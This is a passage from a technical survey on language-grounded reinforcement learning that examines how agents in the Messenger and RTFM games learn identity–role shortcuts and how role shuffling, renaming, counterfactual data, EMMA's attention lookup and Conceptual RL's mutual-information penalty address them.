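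RTFM already works this way, with new assignments in every episode. Zhong and colleagues also randomise the order of the statements in the document, so that an agent can't learn to look in a fixed place. In the simplest version of the game, shuffling removed the advantage of memorising, but it wasn't enough to make the weaker models learn to read. On grids of the same size, every model won about as many evaluation games as training games. But a standard convolutional network won only about a quarter of both, and an earlier method for combining text with images won about half. Only txt2π exceeded 80%.

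It also requires a simulator that can run any role assignment and a source of correct text for each one. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) warns that designing mutually exclusive tasks takes a lot of work, depends heavily on the problem and isn't always possible. Messenger allows any entity to have any role, but a household robot's designer can't make a sponge serve as a knife.

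*Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (2020) objects that randomly changing labels makes a model depend on its context but adds no new information about the tasks. That seems right, so shuffling roles among twelve entities won't teach an agent what a thirteenth is called, or what an unfamiliar word for "enemy" means. The objection has less force if the agent's main fault is ignoring what it could already read.

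Even when roles are random, an agent may not need the manual, because something else on the grid may reveal them. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measured a similar problem in environments with randomised physics. In one, a hidden wind pushed an agent across a grid. They calculated how much knowing the wind would improve a prediction of the next step. Averaged evenly over the whole grid, the improvement was 0.871 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Over the positions the agent actually visited, it was 0.620, and it fell to 0.077 after they accounted for what the agent's position already revealed about the wind. When they moved the agent to a random position every two steps, which removed most of that information, the figure rose to 0.723.

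The equivalent in Messenger would be to assign roles at random but have enemies always chase the agent. The agent could then recognise enemies by their movement without reading the manual. Whoever shuffles the roles should therefore check that positions and movements don't reveal them.

Full shuffling also affects evaluation, because it gives every entity every role in training and leaves none to hold out. A good test score then no longer shows that an agent can handle an entity in a new role. A fairer test would shuffle the roles of some entities and hold out a role for others.

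### Renaming entities

Another option is to change the identities instead of the roles. If the dog was the message and the bird was the enemy in a recorded game, swapping their symbols on the grid and their names in the manual produces a game in which the bird is the message and the dog is the enemy. The recorded actions and rewards are still correct, so renaming works on old recordings, and the simulator doesn't have to be run again.

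This is valid only if identity has no effect of its own on movement or reward. That holds in Messenger but not for many real objects. For example, a robot that learned to grip a cup can't use the same motion on a knife just because someone exchanged the labels. If crowd workers wrote the manuals, a program also has to recognise and replace every synonym and misspelling of an entity's name.

A more radical version gives entities new names in every game, so that there is nothing to remember. Musat and colleagues do something similar by redrawing the internal representations of their rare tokens for every sequence. If all tokens are rare, f_r is 1 and the copying mechanism receives its full training signal. This could work in RTFM, where the same word appears on the grid and in the document. It would not work in Messenger, where an agent has to learn over many games that a particular symbol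 goes with the word "dog" and its synonyms. The agent couldn't learn this if the symbol changed every time, so each symbol has to stay paired with its names.

Recent theory supports renaming over other ways of varying the data. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, consider changes g to an input x that leave the true outcome f unchanged:

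```
f(g(x)) = f(x)
```

They show that training on such altered inputs is equivalent to intervening on the process that produced the inputs, which can reduce the bias from a hidden common cause of input and outcome. In the linear case they analyse, the bias is never larger than with ordinary training, but it is smaller only if the changes affect the spurious features.

In Messenger, the hidden common cause is the designer's choice of which identities to pair with which roles. Rewording the manual or shifting the whole grid one cell to the left changes neither the outcome nor that pairing. Such changes might improve reading in general, but the theory gives no reason to expect them to weaken the shortcut. Renaming changes an entity's identity but keeps its role, so it acts on the feature the shortcut relies on. However, Messenger's policies are far from linear, so the guarantee against doing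 harm may not apply.

### Counterfactual instructions for robots

A closely related problem affects *vision-language-action models*, which take a camera image and an instruction and output a robot's movements. If the training data show a chest of drawers only with the instruction to open a drawer, the model can infer the task from the image without using the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tested such models with new instructions in familiar scenes. All of them did poorly and tended to carry out the task they were trained on in that scene.

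*Counterfactual augmentation* adds examples of what the robot should have done in the same scene under a different instruction. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, built a system that produces these examples from existing recordings. For a wheeled robot, it works as follows:

1. A program cuts each recorded journey into simple segments, such as "turn left" or "go forward", according to how sharply the robot turned.
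2. A small policy learns to carry out these simple commands from the recordings, and picks up habits such as avoiding collisions along the way.
3. At the boundaries between segments, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that handles images and text, looks at the camera image and proposes a different instruction that the robot could have followed, together with the matching simple command. Where the robot turned right towards a hallway, it might propose turning left towards a door.
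4. The small policy generates eight steps of movement for that command, which become an alternative ending to the journey.
5. A larger model trains on the original and the alternative endings together.

The same image now comes with several instructions that lead to different movements, so the image alone no longer determines what to do. Glossop and colleagues justify this with the same quantity as above, the information that one variable adds once another is known. For an action a, an instruction ℓ and an observation o, they derive a lower bound, where c is the simple command:

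```
I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)
```

If four simple commands are equally likely at a junction and each full instruction implies exactly one of them, the instruction provides at least 2 bits of information about the action. If the robot always turns right there, this lower bound is zero. The link between the paper's method and these quantities is only approximate.

The navigation data included 65,000 instructions for 16,000 journeys, plus 86,000 alternative endings. Eleven people checked a sample of 440 instructions and judged only about 60% of those for real journeys and 70% of the counterfactual ones fully correct. The most common error was misdescribing how the robot moved relative to its surroundings. Some alternative endings would probably have caused a collision.

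The method still helped considerably. On 27 navigation tasks in office hallways, a kitchen and a park, the model trained with counterfactuals did 27% better than an otherwise identical model trained without them. Glossop and colleagues also describe this as roughly doubling the success rate, which is consistent if the 27% means percentage points. A version for a robot arm, with 500,000 counterfactual examples, doubled the success rate on tasks with distracting objects on the table. Without distracting objects, the arm did about equally well with either kind of training. This is expected if the improvement comes from paying attention to the instruction, because the arm has little need for the instruction when only one plausible task is in view.

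These experiments did not hold out particular roles for particular objects, so they don't directly test the identity–role shortcut. They do show that even inaccurate counterfactuals can weaken a habit of acting on the scene alone. The system has no images of what the robot would have seen along its alternative routes. Glossop and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why the robot often failed to resume its task after avoiding a person. Its success rate in the hallway fell from 63% to about 40% when someone walked in front of it.

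### When nobody knows the right alternative

Every counterfactual example must specify what should have happened instead. In Messenger, the rules determine this. If the dog becomes the enemy, an agent that touches it loses a point and the game ends. In CAST, a language model and a simple policy guess what should have happened, which is good enough for turning left instead of right. Many changes of role have no such source. Suppose a recording shows a robot pouring from a bottle of water, and someone edits the instructions so that the bottle contains a cleaning chemical. The recording doesn't show how the robot should handle the chemical or what would happen if it spilled. If someone invented an answer and got it wrong, the robot would learn the mistake.

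Akbar and colleagues observe that counterfactual methods generally rest on strong assumptions: a full model of how the data arise, a graph of causes and effects, or extra measured variables. Changes that preserve the outcome require only knowing that it stays the same, but they can't show an agent what to do when the outcome changes. Renaming avoids this limitation in Messenger only because the roles are interchangeable among entities, so a recording of one entity as the enemy is also a valid example of how to treat another in that role.

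*CounterAlign* (2026) uses weaker information. It pairs a robot's successful actions with instructions they were not meant to fulfil, and trains a reward model to recognise the mismatch. The robot then learns from that reward model, so nobody has to supply the correct action for the mismatched instruction. This training can teach the robot that an action doesn't suit an instruction, but not which action does.

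Some of the supposed mismatches will also be valid matches. If the dog and the bird are both to the left of the agent, moving left is correct whichever one the manual describes as the message. *CounterAlign* allows for such cases by treating some pairs as unlabelled instead of wrong.

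## Can the architecture keep identity out of the policy?

Shuffling roles and renaming entities both change the training games. Another approach instead changes the information that reaches the policy. In txt2π, the features for each grid cell begin with the entity's symbol, so the network can learn a habit that applies only to dogs. If the dog's symbol never reached the layers that choose actions, those layers could learn such a habit only from other cues.

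EMMA (Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention), the model that Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan introduced in the Messenger paper, finds the description in the manual that matches each entity, turns it into a vector and puts that vector on the grid in place of the entity's symbol. In their conference slides, they describe the key idea as letting the agent focus on roles, such as enemy, instead of basing decisions on identities, such as wizard.

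### From symbol to sentence

EMMA first passes each description z through BERT, a pretrained language model whose parameters stay fixed, to get one vector t_i for each token. Each vector also reflects the surrounding words, so "target" gets a slightly different vector in a sentence about a dog than in one about a ship.

EMMA then compresses the description into two vectors, a *key* k_z and a *value* v_z:

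```
α = softmax(u_k · t_1, ..., u_k · t_n)     k_z = Σ_i α_i (W_k t_i + b_k)
β = softmax(u_v · t_1, ..., u_v · t_n)     v_z = Σ_i β_i (W_v t_i + b_v)
```

The softmax function turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with higher scores getting larger weights. The token weights α and β determine how much each word contributes to the key and to the value. Training adjusts u, W and b separately for the key and the value, so each can give weight to different words. The key should mostly reflect the entity's name, such as "dog" or "hound", because EMMA uses it for the lookup. The value should mostly reflect the words for role and movement, because the policy receives it.

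Each entity's symbol has its own learned vector, the *query* q_e. EMMA compares the query with every key and uses the results to mix the values:

```
γ(e,z) = softmax over z of (q_e · k_z / √d)
x_e    = Σ_z γ(e,z) v_z
```

Here d is the length of the vectors, and γ(e,z) is the *attention weight* that entity e gives to description z. If the dog's query closely matches one description's key, nearly all its weight goes to that description, and x_e nearly equals that description's value.

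EMMA places each x_e in the cell where its entity stands. The agent has no description, so its cell gets a learned vector of its own. The result is a grid X with the same layout as the original but without the entities' symbols. To show movement, EMMA stacks the grids from the three most recent steps into X′ and computes the probability of each action:

```
π(a | o, Z) = softmax(FFN(Flatten(Conv2D(X′))))
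```

Conv2D is a convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole grid, and FFN is an ordinary feed-forward network.

The symbol enters these equations only through the query. Identity therefore determines which sentence the agent uses, and the policy receives a vector made from that sentence. This fits the causal picture of Messenger, in which an agent needs identity only to find the relevant sentence.

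### The dog as goal, in numbers

The evaluation game from earlier shows how this helps. The dog is the goal, the bird is the message and the fish is the enemy, and each has a role it never had in training.

Suppose the vectors have four numbers, so √d is 2. Each query has a dot product of 8 with the key for its own description and 0 with the other two keys. The scores are then 4, 0 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Suppose also that the first three numbers of a value vector stand for enemy, message and goal, and the fourth is always zero. The dog's description then has the value (0, 0, 1, 0).

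| Entity | Weight on dog's description | Weight on bird's | Weight on fish's | First three numbers of x_e (enemy, message, goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 |
| Bird | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 |
| Fish | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 |

In one of the two training games with this trio, the bird was the goal, and its cell held the vector (0.02, 0.02, 0.96, 0). The dog's cell now holds the same vector. A policy that learned to deliver the message to the cell with that vector will deliver it to the dog, even though the dog's role is new, because the policy's input is the same whether the goal is the dog or the bird.

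### Where identity can still leak

The equations make it easy to leave identity out of the policy, but they don't guarantee it. One leak is through the value vector, because the description contains the entity's name and training may give that name some weight in β. Even if the name's weight is zero, BERT has already mixed information from it into the vectors for nearby words.

In the example, suppose the fourth number of a value is 1 when the description is about the dog. The dog's cell now holds about (0.02, 0.02, 0.96, 0.96). In training, the third and fourth numbers were never both high, because the dog was never the goal. The policy might ignore the fourth number, or it might have learned not to deliver to a cell where that number is high. In the second case, the identity–role shortcut would have survived, with the name in the manual replacing the symbol on the grid.

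The attention weights can also reveal identity. Suppose EMMA has learned to match the bird less strongly than the dog and the fish, so that the bird's score for its correct description is 2 instead of 4 and its weights are roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The bird's vector then contains more of the other two descriptions' values than the dog's or the fish's vector does, and a policy could learn to recognise the bird by that mixture without receiving its name or symbol. Better matching reduces this leak by bringing every entity's weight on its own description closer to 1, but it doesn't reduce the leak through the value vector, because perfect attention passes on the whole value, including any trace of the name.

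Training does little to encourage either leak, because once a policy can read the roles, a name adds nothing to its reward in Messenger. But nothing in EMMA's training penalises keeping the name. Peng and colleagues object to this kind of representation because reward alone can't guarantee that it keeps only what holds across games, and they add an explicit penalty for information about identity.

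### Learning the lookup from reward

EMMA is trained without labels showing which description belongs to which symbol. Every step from the manual to the action is differentiable, so training can calculate how a small change in any parameter would affect the action probabilities. If the agent has the message, walks to the dog and earns a reward, training makes that walk more likely in the same situation. If the policy already tends to approach goal-like vectors, one way to do this is to make the dog's vector more goal-like. That means giving more weight to the description with the goal value, which moves the dog's query towards that description's key.

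But at the start of training, neither half of this process works. If all the scores are equal, each entity gives a third of its weight to each description, and all three end up with the same vector:

```
x_dog = x_bird = x_fish = (v_1 + v_2 + v_3) / 3
```

The policy then receives three identical objects and can only guess. It can't learn to recognize a goal vector until the lookup works at least a little, and the lookup can't improve until the policy responds differently to different vectors.

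Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan therefore trained EMMA with a *curriculum*, starting with the easiest stage and initializing the next with the resulting parameters. Stage 1 is a good first stage because the entities stand still two steps from the agent, and a game lasts at most four steps in Nguyen and Lee's settings, compared with 32 in stage 2. The outcome soon shows whether the agent chose the right entity, and few other actions could have affected it.

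The curriculum seems to affect what EMMA learns as well as how fast. Peng and colleagues trained it on stage 2 from scratch, and it won 96% of training games but 45% of test games, far below the 85% that Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan report. A high training score therefore doesn't show that the lookup will work in new games. Models with this kind of lookup probably don't all need a curriculum, since Nguyen and Lee reuse EMMA's attention inside a world model and train each stage separately, without one.

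### How much do new roles cost?

Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan gave one version of EMMA the true map from descriptions to entities. This version still had to learn from the same training games what the descriptions meant and how to act on them, so comparing it with ordinary EMMA separates failures of grounding from other failures.

| Stage | EMMA, training games won | EMMA, test games won | Version with the true map, test games won |
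|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 85% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 85% | 87% |
| 3 | 22% | 10% | 80% |

Nguyen and Lee list the figures in the first column, 88%, 95% and 22%, as EMMA's test results.

Stage 1 is the most informative about roles, because nothing moves and an agent that followed the identity–role shortcut perfectly would win no test games. The version with the true map won 97% of them, so all the stage's difficulties together, including unfamiliar roles, unfamiliar wording and new combinations of entities, account for the 3% it didn't win.

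That result also limits how much harm the leak through the value vectors could have done. The version with the true map does not depend on attention, but it still learned its value vectors from descriptions that contained names. If the policy had learned from those names that dogs are never goals, it could not have won nearly every game in which a dog was the goal. The vectors may well have contained some information about identity, but the policy hardly acted on it.

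New roles therefore seem to reduce performance only slightly once the agent has the right description for each entity. Most of EMMA's losses in stage 1 probably come from matching descriptions to the wrong entities, a problem it also had in training, where it lost 12% of games. Peng and colleagues report the same 85% test score for EMMA in stage 1 but a higher training score of 98%, which makes the drop 13 points instead of three. EMMA's matching may therefore be less reliable in new games than the original results suggest. New roles are still an unlikely explanation for the drop, because the version with the true map scored 97%.

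In stage 2, the true map adds only two points. Both versions lose at least 13% of games for some other reason, and new movements are a plausible cause because stage 2 introduces them at test. EMMA and txt2π both mastered the same 44 training games, but in Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan's results EMMA won 85% of test games and txt2π almost none.

Removing the symbol may not explain the whole difference, because the models differ in other ways too. Txt2π blends features of the whole text with features of the whole grid, while EMMA gives each entity its own description. EMMA might do better mainly because this makes the manual easier to use, which would reduce the benefit of memorising. A cleaner test would add each symbol's vector back to x_e and change nothing else. If the score on held-out roles then collapsed, the symbol would be the cause.

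The naive Bayes agent is a partial check, because it also gives the policy a description in place of each symbol but can't reliably match the entities from single-combination games. It won 41% of stage 2 test games, against 85% for EMMA and 87% for the version with the true map, so the scores rise with the quality of the match. Removing the symbol isn't enough by itself, because an agent that attaches the wrong description to the dog will treat the dog wrongly even if its policy has no learned bias about dogs.

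A similar design helped in a different environment. *Zero-Shot Compositional Policy Learning via Language Grounding* introduced BABYAI++, in which the link between how things look and how they behave changes from episode to episode, and a text describes the current link. Existing agents that used language did much worse on pairings of appearance and behaviour held out from training, so the paper proposes an attention mechanism that connects the text to what the agent sees. Appearance and behaviour are not quite identity and role, but the problem is similar, because an agent that memorises the training pairings can fail on the held-out ones.

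### Why the lookup fails in stage 3

In stage 3, the true map raises the test score from 10% to 80%. Much of this gain can be explained by EMMA's query, which depends only on the entity's symbol. In this stage, the message and the goal each have an enemy with the same symbol and name. Suppose one mage is the goal and flees, while another is an enemy and chases. Both mages have the same query, so the descriptions get the same weights for both. If the two mage descriptions match the query equally well, both cells receive a vector that is half goal and half enemy.

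Attention can't separate the two mages however long EMMA trains. The policy would have to separate them afterwards, by comparing how each mage moved over the last three steps with a vector that already mixes the two descriptions. This is possible, because a value could represent "fleeing goal" as one feature, distinct from "fleeing" and "goal" separately, but it is much harder than the task the lookup was designed for.

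A rough calculation suggests that EMMA never learned to tell look-alikes apart. An agent that reads every role correctly but can't tell them apart would pick the right message half the time and the right goal half the time, so it would win about 25% of games, or fewer if it sometimes hits an enemy or runs out of time. EMMA won 22% of its *training* games. It had hardly learned to win with familiar roles, so its low test score in stage 3 is weak evidence about held-out ones.

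The other version's map presumably links each description to a specific mage, not just to mages in general, because 80% would otherwise be hard to explain. Nguyen and Lee address the problem inside the lookup by building each query from the entity's movement as well as its symbol, so the queries for two mages that move differently can retrieve different descriptions.

### Inspecting the attention and changing the text

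The attention weights are a more direct check on grounding than the win rate. A researcher can give EMMA a set of descriptions, record γ for every entity and see whether the largest weight falls on the right description. Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan did this and concluded that EMMA learns to map each description to the entity it describes. The 85% win rate already suggested this, but the weights rule out the possibility that EMMA wins while attending to the wrong descriptions.

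High attention weights don't rule out identity leaking through the value vectors. A weight of 0.99 on the dog's description shows that EMMA found the right sentence, but not which parts of it reach the policy. A researcher could train a small classifier to predict an entity's identity from v_z. Success would show that the name is still available, but not that the policy uses it. To test whether the policy does, the researcher could change only the name in the description, keep the attention weights fixed and see whether the agent's action changes.

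Unseen synonyms, deleted descriptions and negated descriptions test different parts of the model. An unfamiliar name for an entity, such as "hound" for the dog, affects the key. If BERT's vector for "hound" is close to its vector for "dog", the query may still match. An unfamiliar word for a role, such as "foe", affects the value. EMMA would find the right description but might not produce a vector that leads the policy to treat the entity as an enemy. All the descriptions in Messenger's test games are new to the agent, so its 85% in the first two stages shows that it can handle a lot of rewording.

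Deleting a description causes a different problem, because the attention weights always add up to 1. If the dog's description is missing from the example above, the dog scores 0 against both remaining descriptions, so each gets a weight of one half. The dog's vector becomes half message and half enemy, although the dog is neither. EMMA cannot represent the absence of a matching description. The policy could still identify the dog by elimination, since the bird and the fish have clear vectors, but every entity in its training games had a description, so it was not trained to do this.

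In stage 1, the agent needs to find only one entity. Deleting one of the three descriptions at random leaves the one it needs in two thirds of games. An agent with perfect grounding should therefore still win at least about two thirds of games, even if it never uses elimination. A higher score would mean that it sometimes guesses correctly or works out the missing role from the other two.

Negation is harder still. A sentence such as "the dog is not the enemy" leaves two possible roles, so the agent has to combine it with the other descriptions. It also tests whether the value vector reflects the whole sentence or just the word "enemy". BERT's vector for "enemy" can carry some information about the "not" before it, but W_v has to preserve that information, and training on plain statements does little to encourage this. A model that only picked out role words would avoid the dog because it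 took the dog for the enemy. The lost game would look the same as one caused by an identity–role shortcut, but the cause would be a misread sentence.

### New roles with two agents

*Entity Divider with Language Grounding in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends Messenger to two agents that work together. The five entities are two messages, two goals and an enemy. In stage 1, the agents win only if each touches a different correct entity. The model, EnDi, builds on EMMA's lookup with a module that selects the entities each agent should deal with. Each agent also learns to predict what the other will do.

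For their test games, Ding and colleagues kept the entities from training but assigned them to roles in new combinations, and wrote the manuals with entirely new sentences.

| Stage | EnDi, training games won | EnDi, test games won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 79% |
| 2 | 81% | 52% |
| 3 | 25% | 11% |

Both agents have to be right to win in stage 1, so the 20-point drop there can't be compared directly with EMMA's three-point drop in the original game. If each agent chose correctly 89% of the time, independently of the other, they would win 0.89 × 0.89, or about 79%, of games. Each agent may therefore handle the new games about as well as EMMA did alone. Two agents that each chose one of the five entities at random would win only 8%.

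Some of the drop also comes from coordination. When Ding and colleagues removed the training signal for predicting the other agent's actions, the stage 1 training score stayed at 99% but the test score fell from 79% to 68%. The lookup was also unchanged, so the extra 11-point loss probably has more to do with agents choosing the same entity than with old roles.

EnDi's results are weaker evidence about held-out roles than the original stage 1 results. Roles and sentences change together, and a new combination of three entities and three roles needn't include a role that is new for any one of them. Ding and colleagues say they follow Messenger's evaluation rules, which would make the test strict, but they describe only the combinations as unseen. They report plain EMMA's results only on training games, where it won 57%, 4% and 2% in the three stages. EnDi clearly learned the two-agent game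 better, but without EMMA's test scores we cannot tell whether it also handled new roles better.

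## How does a mutual-information penalty remove identity?

EMMA's policy never receives an entity's symbol, but it can receive the entity's name through the description, and nothing in EMMA's training discourages this. Conceptual RL (Peng et al., 2023) adds a penalty that raises the training loss when the vector representing an entity reveals which entity it is.

Peng and colleagues call this vector a *concept*, by analogy with human concepts. Someone who has learned to handle enemies in a video game can deal with a new monster whatever its name or appearance. In Messenger, an enemy mage and an enemy dog would ideally have the same concept. The network learns concepts from reward and the penalties, without labels, so they may not match any category that a person would choose.

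### From entities to concepts

For each entity e on the grid, Conceptual RL's encoder reads the text t and produces a concept vector c. This vector replaces e in its cell, and the policy chooses actions from the new grid alone. EMMA follows the same plan, but Conceptual RL's encoder looks up the text several times, and each lookup adds another part to c.

The first lookup resembles EMMA's:

```
q_1 = MLP(e)     k_1 = GRU_key(t)     v_1 = GRU_value(t)
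```

An MLP is a small feed-forward network, and a GRU is a recurrent network that reads the text one token at a time. The attention step that follows works as it does in EMMA. One lookup can be enough for Messenger, where a single description gives the role.

RTFM needs a second step. Its document says that fanatical weapons beat fire monsters, but that makes the fanatical sword useful only if the fire monster is the one to defeat. Later lookups therefore build their queries from the entities together with the concepts found so far:

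```
q_j = SelfAttention(e, c_1, ..., c_(j−1))
```

Self-attention lets the query for one entity include information about the others. The first lookup might identify the fire goblin as the target, and the second could use this to identify the sword as the right weapon.

The network adds noise at the end of each lookup. For each number in the concept, it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, draws ε at random from a standard bell curve, and sets the number to μ + σε.

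### The loss

Peng and colleagues train the encoder and the policy together on a sum of three terms:

```
L = L_RL + α₁ L_CLUB + α₂ L_VIB
```

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, and minimizing it raises the reward. L_CLUB is an estimate of I(e;c), the mutual information between an entity and its concept. L_VIB limits how much information the concept can carry from the text. The weights α₁ and α₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

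The penalty is intended to remove leaks like the one in the previous section's example, where the dog's vector had a third number that meant "goal" and a fourth that meant "dog". The fourth number doesn't help the agent win, so EMMA's loss is the same with or without it. In Conceptual RL, the fourth number increases I(e;c), so training can lower the loss by removing that number.

The encoder could also reduce I(e;c) to zero by giving every entity the same concept, but then the policy couldn't distinguish the goal from the enemy and would lose reward. The weights therefore have to balance the penalty against the reward. This balance is delicate in Messenger because no entity has all three roles in training, so even a perfect role label reveals some information about identity.

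### Scoring matched and mismatched pairs

Mutual information compares how well the entity predicts its concept with how common that concept is overall:

```
I(e;c) = average of [ log p(c | e) − log p(c) ]
```

The second part is hard to calculate when c is a long vector of continuous numbers, because p(c) is an average over every entity. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, found a way around this. The name stands for "contrastive log-ratio upper bound". CLUB replaces log p(c) with the average score of shuffled pairs, in which a concept meets an entity drawn at random:

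```
CLUB = average of log p(c | e) over matched pairs
     − average of log p(c | e) over shuffled pairs
```

If concepts reveal nothing about identity, shuffled pairs score as well as matched ones and the estimate is zero.

Suppose there are two equally common entities, the dog and the mage, and the encoder has two concepts, A and B. The "leaky" encoder below assigns the dog concept A 90% of the time and the mage concept B 90% of the time. The scores are in bits (base-2 logarithms).

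| Encoder and predictor | Matched pairs | Shuffled pairs | CLUB estimate | True information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each entity gets A and B equally often | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky encoder, correct probabilities | −0.469 | −1.737 | 1.268 | 0.531 |
| Leaky encoder, predictor ignores the entity | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Leaky encoder, predictor has the entities reversed | −3.005 | −1.737 | −1.268 | 0.531 |

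With the correct probabilities, CLUB's estimate for the leaky encoder is more than twice the true value. The estimate is never too low, because the average of the logarithms of several numbers is never greater than the logarithm of the numbers' average. CLUB therefore subtracts too small a number unless entity and concept are independent. Cheng and colleagues prove that the estimate is exact in that case. An overestimate is useful for a penalty because pushing it down to zero also forces the true information to zero, whereas a lower bound could fall to zero without reducing the information.

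CLUB requires the probability of a concept given the entity, across all texts, but Conceptual RL's encoder only gives the probability for a particular entity and a particular text. Conceptual RL therefore trains a second network, q(c | e), to predict the probability CLUB requires. With a learned predictor the guarantee no longer holds, as the last two rows of the table show. A predictor that ignores the entity gives an estimate of zero even though the encoder still leaks half a bit. A predictor that swaps the two entities gives a negative estimate, which would reward the encoder for leaking.

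Cheng and colleagues work out exactly when this happens. They measure distance between distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise. If the predictor's pairs are the ones it would generate by drawing an entity and then predicting its concept, then:

```
estimate − I(e;c) = KL(shuffled pairs ‖ predictor's pairs)
                  − KL(matched pairs ‖ predictor's pairs)
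```

The estimate is an upper bound on the mutual information if and only if the predictor is at least as close to the matched pairs as to the shuffled ones. Even when this condition fails, the estimate is below the true value by at most ε if the predictor's divergence from the true conditional probabilities is at most ε.

The predictor also has to follow an encoder that keeps changing. Cheng and colleagues alternate between the two in every training iteration:

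1. Run the encoder on a batch of examples to get matched pairs.
2. Update the predictor to make those pairs more probable.
3. Calculate the estimate from matched and shuffled pairs.
4. Update the encoder to lower the estimate.

If the predictor lags behind the encoder during training, the encoder can lower the penalty by changing how it represents the dog without making the dog any harder to identify. Peng and colleagues describe the predictor only as a multi-layer network and don't report its accuracy in the main text, so it's unclear whether their mutual-information estimate was actually an upper bound during training.

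In Cheng and colleagues' own tests, on pairs of 20-dimensional vectors with known mutual information, CLUB's estimates had a smaller mean squared error than those of five established methods. However, estimators of this kind can fail in ways that are easy to miss. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* showed that for some, including the MINE method in Cheng and colleagues' comparison, the variance can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. It also found that some estimators broke basic rules, such as the rule that information from independent sources adds up. These results are not about CLUB, but they are a good reason to test for identity separately instead of trusting a low penalty.

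### Limiting what the concept takes from the text

The other penalty is a *variational information bottleneck*. A full information bottleneck limits the information kept about the input while preserving what matters for the output. Peng and colleagues use only the limit, since the reward already favours concepts that help the agent win.

This penalty doesn't need a predictor. As *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) explains, an upper bound is possible when the conditional distribution is known, for example when one variable is a noisy representation that a network produces. Here the encoder supplies μ and σ, which define that distribution completely. The only unknown is how concepts are distributed overall, and the method substitutes a standard bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For each number in the concept, the penalty in nats is:

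```
KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1) ) = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)
```

A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 is pure noise and adds nothing to the penalty, while one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 carries a clear signal and adds about 2.3 nats. Training should keep such a signal only if it raises the reward enough to offset the penalty.

The bottleneck penalizes all information from the text equally, whether it comes from role words or names. Because the policy needs the role words but not the names, this penalty should also tend to remove identity, so its effect overlaps with CLUB's. It is a crude measure of information because it assumes that concepts follow a standard normal distribution, and their real distribution may look nothing like one. Cheng and colleagues consider that assumption "unduly strong" and blame it for large errors.

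### Messenger results

Peng and colleagues trained Conceptual RL separately on each Messenger stage for 30 million steps, then tested it on unseen games without further training. The table gives their reported averages and standard deviations over five random seeds.

| Stage | Model | Training games won | Test games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EMMA | 98 ± 2.1% | 85 ± 1.4% |
| 1 | Conceptual RL | 98 ± 1% | 88 ± 2.5% |
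| 2 | EMMA | 96 ± 2% | 45 ± 12% |
| 2 | Conceptual RL | 98 ± 2% | 76 ± 5% |
| 3 | EMMA | 19 ± 2.9% | 10 ± 0.8% |
| 3 | Conceptual RL | 43 ± 5% | 32 ± 1.9% |

Several of the EMMA figures seem to come from the published Messenger paper by Wang and Narasimhan (later cited as Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan) rather than from new measurements. The test results for stages 1 and 3 match that paper down to the standard deviations. The training results for those stages also appear there, but 98 ± 2.1% is txt2π's training score in stage 1, and 19 ± 2.9% is EMMA's score on only the single-combination games of stage 3. EMMA's overall training scores were 88% in stage 1 and 22% in stage 3.

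Peng and colleagues most likely copied these four figures from the earlier table, two of them from the wrong cells. If so, the figures come from three seeds instead of five, and EMMA's drop in stage 1 is three points, as originally reported. The 13-point drop in Peng and colleagues' table would then no longer be a reason to doubt EMMA's lookup.

Conceptual RL leads by only three points in stage 1, which tests new roles without the complication of movement. A larger lead was possible, because the version of EMMA with the true map from descriptions to entities won 97% of games. A high score doesn't require a penalty on identity, since Nguyen and Lee report that their world-model agent, which has no such penalty, won every stage 1 test game.

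The stage 3 lead is larger and probably real, especially since the borrowed EMMA score comes from an agent that had the benefit of a curriculum. But most of this lead was already there in training, where Conceptual RL won 43% of games and EMMA won 22%. Between training and test, Conceptual RL's win rate fell 11 points and EMMA's fell 12. Conceptual RL evidently learned the game better, but the similar drops give little evidence that it copes better with new roles.

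It is less clear how the agent learned to deal with the look-alike enemies. Under the published equations, two mages on the same grid have nearly identical queries in every lookup, because the queries depend on an entity's symbol and not on its movement. Yet the agent's 43% win rate is well above the roughly 25% it could reach if it read every role but couldn't tell look-alikes apart. The policy itself may have learned to separate them by their movement.

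### Did EMMA win 45% or 85% of stage 2 test games?

The main evidence for the penalty comes from stage 2, where Conceptual RL won 76% of test games and EMMA won 45% in Peng and colleagues' results. However, the Messenger paper reports that EMMA, which has no such penalty, won 85% (standard deviation 0.6 points), nine points more than Conceptual RL.

| Model | Training before stage 2 | Seeds | Training games won | Test games won |
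|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA, Wang and Narasimhan | Stage 1 | 3 | 95% | 85 ± 0.6% |
| EMMA, Peng and colleagues | None | 5 | 96% | 45 ± 12% |
| Conceptual RL | None | 5 | 98% | 76 ± 5% |

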